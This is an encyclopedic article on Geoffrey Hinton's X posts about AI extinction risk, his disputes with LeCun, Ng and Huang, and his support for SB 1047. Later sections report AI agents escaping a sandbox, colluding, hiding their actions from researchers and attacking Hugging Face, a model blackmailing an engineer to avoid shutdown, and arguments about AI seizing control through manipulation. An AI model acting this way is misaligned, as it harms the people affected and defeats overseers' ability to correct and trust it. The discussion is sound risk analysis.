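# Geoffrey Hinton's X account and its warnings about AI extinction risk

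## Who writes the account, what it posts and who follows it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). He posts as @geoffreyhinton on X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023. Since leaving Google in May 2023, he has occasionally used the account to warn of extinction risk, the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. He also posts about many other subjects, and the warnings make up a smaller share of his posts than press coverage of the account might suggest.

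Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972. After some years in California and at Carnegie Mellon, he moved to Toronto, where he is now professor emeritus, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey E Hinton* page. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and joined by connections of adjustable strength. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation popular for training these networks. The program measures how far the network's answer is from the right one, then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. Developers still train large AI models this way, repeating the process over a great many examples. Hinton credits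 Rumelhart with the basic idea, and other researchers had published versions of it in the 1970s. But Hinton was the first to use the method to learn word embeddings, according to *Geoffrey Hinton*, a profile from the Vector Institute, the Toronto research institute he advises. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that stand for words, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and language models depend on them.

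In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a neural network that won the main image-recognition contest and persuaded much of the field that the approach worked. Google bought their small company for $44 million the next year, as Prakash (2023) recounts in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google and says he regrets his life’s work*. Hinton worked there half-time for the next decade, rising to vice president and engineering fellow. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. On 1 May 2023 he announced in a *New York Times* interview that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he posted on X that the company had acted responsibly. The models had improved faster than he expected, and he had come to think that the potential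 profits would overwhelm any incentive to hold back, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an article in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter. He also said that at 75 he was too old for technical work.

Most people who take Hinton's warnings seriously have never read his papers and could not assess them if they did, so they judge his story instead. His nickname, "the Godfather of AI", which opens the entry *Geoffrey Hinton* in The Canadian Encyclopedia, reflects his part in making the thing he fears, and his prizes show that other scientists rate the work highly. His resignation also looks like testimony against interest, because he no longer had an employer's product to promote. When the head of an AI company calls AI dangerous, a listener may suspect an advertisement for its power. Within days after he left, powerful people were asking for his advice, among them Elon Musk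 and the White House, as Royle (2023) reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*. By October 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) could suggest that he was perhaps more famous for his campaign since 2023 than for his research.

Hinton seems to deserve some of this authority. His resignation was probably a smaller sacrifice than the story implies, since he was past the usual retirement age, worked half-time and had sold his company ten years before. Knowing how networks learn does not make anyone a good forecaster of what governments and companies will do with them, but it is relevant to how quickly the systems might improve and whether anybody understands what they have learned. Those are two of the main questions for a person worried about extinction. Ng's newsletter called Hinton's thoughts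 on the risks "exceptionally well informed", which seems fair on those two points.

A column in the technology newsletter Disconnect, first published in the *Toronto Star* after the Nobel announcement, likened Hinton's case to the ELIZA effect, the habit of projecting human traits onto software. The name comes from a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA understood nothing, but its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, found that people wanted to believe it did. In effect, the columnist argues that Hinton overestimates what programs understand. That may be right about some of his claims, but the comparison is weak. Weizenbaum's users knew little about how ELIZA worked, whereas Hinton has spent fifty years studying what networks represent internally, so a critic would need to show where he is wrong.

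### What he posts

The most detailed public figures on the account come from Digg, a former general link-sharing site that now aggregates AI news. Digg follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, chosen based on who follows whom on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. A copy of its Hinton profile stored in June 2026 lists 613,900 followers and 28 accounts he follows. His biography is just "deep learning", which means the use of neural networks with many layers, and doesn't mention the Nobel Prize or any danger from AI.

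The profile also sorts 71 of his recent posts by topic. The last column below turns Digg's percentages back into posts.

| Topic | Share | Posts out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning research | 41% | 29.1 |
| AI safety | 23.9% | 17.0 |
| Canadian politics | 10.6% | 7.5 |
| AI startups | 9.3% | 6.6 |
| Fraud warnings | 7.2% | 5.1 |
| AI regulation | 4.9% | 3.5 |
| Criticism of AI companies | 3.1% | 2.2 |

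AI safety, AI regulation and criticism of AI companies together make up 31.9% of the posts, or roughly 23, which is less than the share for research alone. Counting every post on Canadian politics as AI policy would raise the total to only 42.5%. The account is therefore not mainly a warning channel, unless Digg's software misfiled about 13 posts in the same direction. Actual warnings probably make up less than a third of the posts, because "AI safety" also includes many that warn of nothing, such as notices of talks. The posts about extinction and those against OpenAI's restructuring have drawn most of the attention, but they are a small part of what Hinton writes.

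The table still deserves some caution. The sorting is automatic. Digg takes in posts from X as they appear and runs sentiment analysis and clustering on them, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site and not a strong source. There is no sign that a person checks the labels. One post out of 71 is 1.4%, and no whole number of posts gives the 10.6% or 4.9% in the last column, so the software presumably splits some posts between topics or weights them in a way that Digg does not explain. Digg also does not state what period the 71 posts cover. This matters because a run of posts from one election campaign or one legal fight could inflate a category that is nearly empty in other months.

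Some of Hinton's posts are hard to sort into Digg's seven topics. On 7 June 2025 he posted about LawZero, an organisation that Yoshua Bengio had just launched to develop AI that is safe by design, according to Blockchain.News' *geoffreyhinton AI News List*. This could count as AI safety, as research or, at a stretch, as a startup. On 11 August he wrote that large cuts to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in American universities, would harm the future of the United States. None of the seven topics quite fits that post. Blockchain.News supplies dates and subjects for such posts, but it is a poor guide to what they mean because its summaries read as machine-made and slant everything towards investors and business opportunities.

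On 8 June 2025, Hinton warned his followers that *Modern AI Revolution*, a book sold on Amazon under his name, was a scam that had nothing to do with him, and he asked Amazon to remove it, according to Blockchain.News' *Geoffrey Hinton Calls Out 'Modern AI Revolution' Amazon Book Scam* (2025). The article also links the post to a fall in the price of AI-themed cryptocurrencies within hours, but its only evidence is the timing. Hinton's name is useful to scammers because people trust him, and if 7% of the account's posts are warnings like this one, more of them deal with fraud than with AI regulation.

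The closest thing to a dated research post is a notice of 10 October 2025, in which he advertised three lectures by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans on 10, 11 and 12 November. Toronto companies sponsored the lectures, and tickets cost $10. The post announces somebody else's research, and a classifier might well label it as safety instead. No reliable account seems to exist that dates a post about a startup and names the company, so it is unclear whether Hinton had a declared interest in any firm he wrote about. The question is fair because he has already sold one AI company, and his good opinion would be valuable to another.

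How often Hinton posts is also uncertain. Blockchain.News lists five of his posts between 30 May and 10 October 2025, about one every four weeks. But Blockchain.News picks posts likely to interest its readers, so five is a minimum. At that pace, the 71 posts in Digg's sample would cover about five years, going back to when Hinton still worked at Google and said little in public about extinction. He very likely posts more often, which would make the sample more recent, but the available figures don't show by how much.

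### Who follows him, and what the count shows

The followers on Digg's profile include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; Elon Musk, who owns X and the AI developer xAI; and LeCun and Ng. Ng led the Google Brain team when Hinton first joined it as a summer intern, and LeCun worked with Hinton as a young researcher, long before they shared a prize. By 2017, Hinton had also mentored more than 30 doctoral students, several of whom had become leaders in machine learning, according to the University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation* (2017). With these connections, his account would probably have an expert following whatever he posted.

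Hinton's following is large for the field but not exceptional. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) lists rounded follower counts for several prominent accounts as of May 2026. Altman had 4.9 million followers, eight times as many as Hinton, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy had 1.0 million. LeCun had 0.6 million and Hassabis had 0.5 million, both close to Hinton's count.

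A profile page from Lessie AI, a site that compiles such pages about professionals, lists a second figure for Hinton of 527,700 followers. A copy of the page dates from the end of May 2026, weeks before Digg's. If both numbers were current, he would have gained some 86,000 followers in about a month, which is hard to believe. Lessie's number is more likely old. The page gives no date for it, and no dated earlier count seems to be available from a better source, so it is unclear from these figures how fast the following has grown, or whether the resignation or the Nobel Prize brought a jump.

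A follower count does not measure how many people read an account's posts. Some followers are dormant or automated accounts, and others may follow Hinton for his work on neural networks and have no interest in his warnings. X's software also chooses what each user sees, so many followers never see a given post. Bose cites a median response rate of between 0.04% and 0.15% of followers per post for institutional accounts with more than a million followers. Smaller accounts tend to get proportionally more responses, and Hinton is not an institution, so the range does not apply directly to him, but it suggests that only a small share of an account's followers may read a given post.

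The follower count can also understate an account's audience, because people who do not follow the account see its posts when others share them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on X with a thread about his safety concerns. The post passed 100 million views within days, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). That is more than 160 times the number of Hinton's followers. Bose, who compared posts by technology leaders with posts by critics and journalists about AI and jobs, argues that follower numbers do not fully explain who gets attention. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Bose corrects for audience size by dividing by the logarithm of the follower count, which makes little difference. The leaders had nine times the followers, yet the correction only lowers their advantage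 from 3.12 times to 2.69. The sample also did not include Hinton.

It is unclear whether Hinton's warnings reach more people than the research. View counts on his own posts would settle this. X displays them under each post, but no one seems to have published a tally.

Axios describes X as a group chat for people who work on AI or follow it obsessively, and notes that they are a tiny subset of its users. The network had about 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January 2026. Even if all of Hinton's followers used it daily, they would make up less than half a percent of that, so most of the public will never see his posts on X itself. Some of the people who build and finance AI do see them, and Musk, one of the famous names on the list, has answered him. In a dispute unrelated to extinction risk, Hinton called in early March 2025 for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of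 science, to expel Musk, who was one of its fellows. Musk replied on X that Hinton was "carelessly ignorant, cruel", as Hogg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk labels Geoffrey Hinton ‘carelessly ignorant, cruel’*.

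## What he posts about extinction, and how other researchers answer

Hinton makes his case about extinction on X in short posts, many of them replies to people who disagree. None of the best-known posts contains the whole argument. Readers will find a timeline, one hard question and several retorts on the account, but some steps of the argument appear only in interviews.

Hinton first posted about when machines might pass human intelligence. On 2 May 2023, the day after he announced that he had left Google, a user reminded him that he used to expect this in 30 to 50 years and asked for his new estimate. On 3 May he answered "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". He added that he might be totally wrong and that nobody really knows, which in his view is the reason to worry now. That reasoning makes sense if preparation takes years and the early end of the range might be right. The range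 runs from May 2028 to May 2043, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

On 5 May he posted twice on the subject. In a reply to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, he asked what the plan was for making sure that something much smarter than people would not manipulate them into giving it control. In the other post he wrote that AI development should continue because the possible benefits were so great, but with "comparable resources" for safety (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). He didn't say what "comparable" meant. That October he, Yoshua Bengio and 22 other experts proposed in a paper that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Safety would then get half as much as all other AI research, less than an equal share but probably far more than it was getting.

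In 2023 Hinton was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", and CNN that China would carry on if the United States stopped. He may have become gloomier since. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, from November 2026, takes its headline from his remark that people might have done better never to develop AI. But that remark expresses regret about the past, and he had already expressed regret about his work in 2023.

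On 5 February 2026, Hinton (2026) called the International AI Safety Report essential reading for anyone who wants to write or talk about AI risks. Bengio had released the report, a review of AI's abilities and risks, two days earlier. Hinton's post contains no forecast and no new argument. A stored copy shows 185,100 views, about 30% of his follower count that June, though one person can account for several views.

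### The argument behind the posts

Pieced together from the posts and interviews, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will become much more intelligent than people, perhaps soon. (Post of 3 May 2023.)
2. A system that pursues goals will form sub-goals, and gaining control helps with almost any goal. (Interviews.)
3. A much smarter system could manipulate people into giving it control. (Post of 5 May 2023, as a question; interviews explain how.)
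4. If such a system took over, people would get no second chance. (Interview, October 2026.)

A sub-goal is a step towards a main goal, such as buying food in order to cook dinner. In May 2023 Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that a system able to create its own sub-goals would very quickly realise that getting more control was a good sub-goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises a fuller example he gave the *Atlantic* in September 2026. In it, someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one works out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and that getting rid of them is probably not what they meant.

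The example partly counts against Hinton, because in it more intelligence removes the danger. He answers that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. At present, he says, these systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal someone gives them. A system may also protect its own survival to finish the job, and he thinks even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control because that is how to get things done.

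His post to Domingos didn't explain how the manipulation would work, but he did so at a conference that same week. He said AI systems will have learned to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, and that even if they "can't directly pull levers", they can get people to do so. He repeated the point on *60 Minutes* in October 2023 (Fortune, 2024). If he is right, keeping an AI away from weapons and machinery offers limited protection, because it can still talk to the people who operate them.

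The argument's four steps end in a loss of control. This supports a claim of existential risk, which covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future, but not a claim of extinction itself. Extinction requires a further premise, that a system in control would have some reason to remove people, and Hinton says only that it *may* derive sub-goals of that kind. He tends to treat existential risk and extinction as the same thing, as do many of his critics.

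### The critics and his replies

Domingos had posted that most AI researchers think the idea of AI ending civilisation is "baloney". Hinton replied that for a long time most people thought the earth was flat, then asked his question about manipulation.

The remark about the flat earth is weak. It shows that a majority can be wrong, which Domingos can accept, but gives no reason to think this majority is. It also compares AI researchers with the general public of the past, who had no relevant expertise. The question was much better, because a researcher who thinks superhuman AI is unlikely can still be asked what happens if it arrives.

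Domingos gave no survey in support of his claim. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which appeared later that month, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's Sam Altman and about 375 other scientists, academics and business leaders signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that leading AI pioneers backed a warning in September 2026 from the Anthropic researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Signatures show that the worry isn't a fringe view now, but they can't show what most researchers believe, since people who disagree don't sign.

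Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI, suggested on 3 May 2023 that people stop asking AI researchers when machines will be "smarter than people" and instead ask cognitive scientists, who know something about human intelligence. Her point is reasonable, because the phrase means little without an account of human intelligence. Hinton replied "I am a cognitive scientist" the next day.

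He has a good claim to the title, but his reply shows only that he is qualified to comment. Other people who study the mind are less alarmed. In autumn 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, shared a paper by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues, in a post preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Gopnik and her colleagues describe large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) as "cultural technologies" that can imitate millions of human writers. By their account an LLM is closer to a library than to a rival mind, and Hinton's one-line answer does not rebut that.

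In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. Lobbyists, he said, then used that fear to argue for damaging laws. He objected mainly to licensing requirements. A large company can afford the lawyers and paperwork that a licence requires, but a small open-source project often cannot, so a safety rule may also remove a competitor. Ng and LeCun both later opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

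Hinton replied on 31 October that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy. He offered "a datapoint that does not fit": he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) lists Hinton among those who had promoted the claim Ng attacked, although Ng had named nobody.

This defends Hinton's own sincerity fairly well, but it does not answer what Ng said about companies. Google, OpenAI and others could exaggerate the danger for profit while a former employee sincerely believed in it, and his sincerity might even make their lobbying more effective. Ng's argument also has a gap. A company can have a selfish reason to spread a true claim, so the motive is a reason to examine the evidence more carefully but is little evidence of how large the risk is.

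LeCun accepted part of this. He wrote that some of the worried leaders were sincere but wrong, and that an "unwarranted superiority complex" led them to think they could be trusted with AI but the public could not. He told Hinton on X that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

He made a more developed case than his quarrels with Hinton suggest. He argued that LLMs contain a lot of knowledge but are bad at planning, logic and understanding the physical world, and that making them bigger would not fix this. He expected alignment, or making AI do what people intend, to proceed by repeated refinement, with customers and regulators forcing out systems that misbehaved. He thought openness made AI safer, as it does other software, partly because defenders would have the same tools as attackers.

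Around the start of November 2023, LeCun asked on X whether Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," Hinton replied, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones. LeCun answered that AI is meant to make humanity smarter, not to wipe out cities, and that he did not see the relevance. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* reports the exchange.

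Neither man's argument is especially strong. Hinton is right that giving everyone a dangerous capability need not favour the defenders, but his argument depends on AI models being dangerous in a similar way, which LeCun disputes. LeCun's answer about purpose misses the argument about sub-goals, which is that an AI could do harm while pursuing harmless aims.

Later that month Hinton tried something more interesting. LeCun, he wrote, thinks the risk of a takeover is "miniscule", and so must put a big weight on his own opinion and hardly any on those of equally qualified experts. Suppose LeCun allowed a one-in-ten chance that experts who put the risk at 10% had it right. His own figure should then be at least 1%, which is hardly minuscule. But the same reasoning obliges Hinton to lower his estimate out of respect for LeCun. LeCun replied that the experts' assumptions were wrong, according to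 Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*. (Benzinga also describes Hinton as a long-time advocate of a pause, which does not fit his post of 5 May.)

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of both men, thought neither had won the argument. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, he judged that Hinton had only an intuition that neural networks understand anything, and LeCun only a hope that things would turn out well. That seems a little harsh on LeCun, whose claim about repeated refinement is a real argument, though it depends on people surviving each failure long enough to correct it.

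### The 10% to 20% estimate

Hinton's best-known number comes from interviews. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he puts the risk of AI killing everyone within the next few decades at between 10% and 20%. *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025) summarises a July 2025 interview in which he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes the 10% to 20% as the chance of societal collapse. A society can collapse while most of its members live, and catastrophic harm might mean something milder still, so anyone who quotes the number should check which outcome it refers to.

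Hinton's estimate is best read as a personal judgement that the risk is far from negligible but also far from certain. It isn't based on a model or a count of past cases. He told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates amount to a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, attacked the figure on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. He said it was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He called such predictions hurtful because they could put young people off college, and said that all of Hinton's had been wrong. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that his example was Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists. According to 董 in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, Huang argued that AI has instead increased the demand for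 radiologists by letting hospitals handle more cases.

Huang is right that the number has no scientific derivation, as Hinton had already conceded. Huang's point about the radiologists is also fair. Hinton misjudged how quickly software with one skill would replace a whole profession, and he could be making a similar mistake about timelines now. But "all of his predictions" is plainly too strong, because Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work, and Nvidia now makes a fortune from the chips that run them. Huang also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Like Hinton, he gave a probability without a model to support it, although for a much shorter period.

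Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison assumes the 10%, so it doesn't help against someone who rejects that figure. It does show that the exact number matters little. Most people would also refuse the bus at 1%, and a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives in a world of eight billion. The bus comparison is also misleading because a passenger can easily wait for the next one, whereas giving up AI would mean losing benefits that Hinton himself thinks are large.

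### Where they part

Hinton and LeCun were always closer on timing than the tone of the posts suggests. LeCun accepted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence, but thought it would take years if not decades, according to Digital Trends. Hinton said in April 2025 that AI had developed even faster than he expected, citing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). By October 2026 he was saying people had only "a couple of years" to adapt, which is close to the early end of his original range.

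Events since 2023 have favoured Hinton here. TechSpot reported that LeCun used to say LLMs were not as smart as a house cat. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, and in September Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Systems that plan very poorly would be unlikely to do either. LeCun could fairly reply that modern agents have training and tools that the bare LLMs of 2023 lacked, but he had predicted that systems built on the same design would stay dumb. To settle the rest of the disagreement, the two sides would have to agree in advance on a list of long, open-ended jobs and see when AI working without help does all of them better than people. Mitchell's complaint still applies because, without such a list, each side can choose its own meaning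 of "smarter".

Whether such systems would seek control is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off, worked out how to collaborate, and hidden what they were doing from the researchers. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which took place after it added safeguards. Hinton also cites cases in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. He told the *Guardian* that a few years ago people dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents that learn to talk to each other.

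Huang blames the same events on engineering faults, saying that the testers failed to isolate the agents and that nobody had told the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits. He describes AI as software that has an objective but no will. He advised the labs "don't ship the product", and said they should shut down if they cannot contain their experiments. Klein objected that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone, citing a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees. Huang denied that anyone was forcing the labs to ship untested products. But these agents did their damage during testing, so holding back a release would not have prevented it, and only his advice about containment is relevant.

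The escapes seem to be moderate evidence for Hinton's view. The agents were told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, so an attack was close to the assignment. But they found for themselves the methods of collaborating and deceiving the researchers, much as the argument about sub-goals predicts. Whether they have a "will" matters less than Huang suggests, because the argument requires only an objective and some skill at finding ways to reach it. Still, an agent that breaks rules to complete a hacking task is very different from one that seeks power over people whatever its task. The damage was also reversible, so LeCun can say that this is how engineers learn. Hinton himself seems to expect a disaster that people survive, since he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

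A better test would give agents ordinary work that involves no hacking, leave access they do not need within reach, and measure how often they take it. A steady fall in that rate as models became more capable would strongly support Huang and LeCun, while a rise would strongly support Hinton. Even if the agents never took the extra access, some doubt would remain, because agents that can deceive researchers might behave well only during tests.

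Huang and Hinton disagree about whether a guess should guide policy, which no experiment can decide. Huang wants evidence first, and he has a point that anyone can invent a small probability of an enormous disaster and use it to justify almost anything. Hinton thinks that by the time there is solid evidence, it could be too late to act. They are closer in practice, since Huang supports third-party safety auditors and Hinton wants the government to have independent evaluators. On the day of the *Guardian* interview, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists also called for a global body that would write containment rules for models that can hack and keep a record of every failure, according to Constantin. That record would give both men a rate of escapes to argue from, but someone would still have to work out how often an escape could lead to a takeover.

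## His support for SB 1047 and his posts against OpenAI's restructuring

Hinton was asking for outside checks on AI companies well before the autumn of 2026. In 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for the most expensive AI models. He supported it through letters and a press statement, but apparently not on X. In 2025 he opposed OpenAI's restructuring, a plan to change how the company's nonprofit parent relates to its business. He signed a letter against the plan and then posted about it on X.

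### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It could also cover companies that spent more than $10 million training such a model further. In June, a RAND Corporation researcher said that no existing system would qualify, as Pillay and Booth reported in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024).

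Under SB 1047, a developer would have to protect a model against intruders, prepare a way to shut it down and publish a safety plan, leaving out trade secrets, before training it. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, which is the part closest to Hinton's own worry. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

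The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care and let the state attorney general hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would not have made them pay for every disaster. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, put the fine for a first violation that led to harm at 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and at 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the threshold, that is $10 million and then $30 million. The bill would also have given whistleblower protection to employees who spoke up about dangers.

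### What Hinton did for the bill

On 7 August 2024 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that the bill had no licensing regime and that companies would assess their own risks. They also wrote that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops.

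Senator Scott Wiener's office published a statement from Hinton in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release about the Assembly's 49–15 vote. Hinton said he was still passionate about AI's potential to save lives through science and medicine, but "it’s critical that we have legislation with real teeth". Wiener's office reprinted the same statement in a release after the veto.

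Praise for the bill's real teeth is compatible with the letter's description of it as "remarkably light-touch", although the pairing is a little odd. A law can require little paperwork in advance and still punish carelessness heavily. But the letter understates what the bill demanded. A company would not have needed a government agency's permission to release a model, but it could not lawfully have released one that posed an unreasonable risk, and its lawyers would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant before any court had.

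His third contribution was to sign a 9 September appeal in which around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta urged Newsom to sign the bill. The signatories included Hinton as a former Google researcher, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers.

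Hinton has no known post on X about SB 1047, though he may have written one. VentureBeat places his endorsement of the employees' letter one day before Yann LeCun replied on a Wednesday, which suggests 10 September, but Axios listed him among the signers on 9 September. A post on X would explain the later date, but so would imprecise dating. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk posted on X in late August that California should "probably" pass the bill.

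### The case against it, and the answers

LeCun wrote on X that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". VentureBeat presents this as a rebuke to Hinton, but the remark fits the young employees who signed the letter far better, because Hinton had fifty years of experience and did not work for an AI company.

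The August letter had already included a reply to a similar complaint from investors. If the risks really were science fiction, the reply went, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if no disaster ever came. The letter's better argument was that nobody knew when the risks would arrive, and that some might arrive within years. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, less than two years later, suggests that the employees had judged near-term abilities better than LeCun had, although the target was not a power grid.

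Andrew Ng raised a different objection in *TIME*, writing that the bill made "the fundamental mistake of regulating a general purpose technology rather than applications" (quoted in VentureBeat). The same model can draft a birthday message or help somebody plan an attack, so Ng would regulate what people do with the model rather than the model itself. After the veto, Ng (2024) added in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the bill was confusing, would have raised costs without making anyone safer, and had nearly dealt a major blow to open-source AI.

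His rule works well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect, but badly for a person who wants to build a weapon, since that application is already illegal and the builder does not ask for approval. It also misses harm during testing, before a model has any application, like the attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have put duties on the developer starting before training, so its supporters seem to have had the better argument on this point.

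Ng's objection about open source was stronger, at least at first. A developer that publishes a model cannot recall it or control what others make of it, so a duty to shut it down could amount to a ban on publishing. In response, Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only models still under the developer's control. Pillay and Booth report that developers would also have had limited liability for versions that others had changed significantly. Anthropic, which had opposed the bill at first, decided after the amendments that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks. Some critics kept attacking provisions that the bill did not contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the reach of the "kill switch" among their errors.

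Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would hold large systems to strict standards even for the most basic functions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI was heading and could keep pace with it, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

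Wiener replied that the governor was criticizing the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

Newsom's two complaints don't really contradict each other, since a badly placed threshold can catch harmless systems and miss harmful ones. The bill partly addressed his concern about keeping pace, because from 2027 a state agency could have reset the computing threshold. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor. An analysis for the California State Assembly presented this as reassurance, noting that only a new law could change the figure. If training gets cheaper, though, the fixed floor becomes a loophole, and a dangerous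 model that cost $20 million would have escaped the bill entirely. That is a much better reason to improve the threshold than to go another year without a law.

### What California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by three experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, based on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 and relies on transparency.

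| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Follow it and publish a redacted copy | Follow it and publish a redacted copy |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | No particular standard; developers explain what they do |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
| Liability | Fines tied to the cost of training, rising after a first violation | Civil penalties for breaking the act, but no new liability for harm |
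| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

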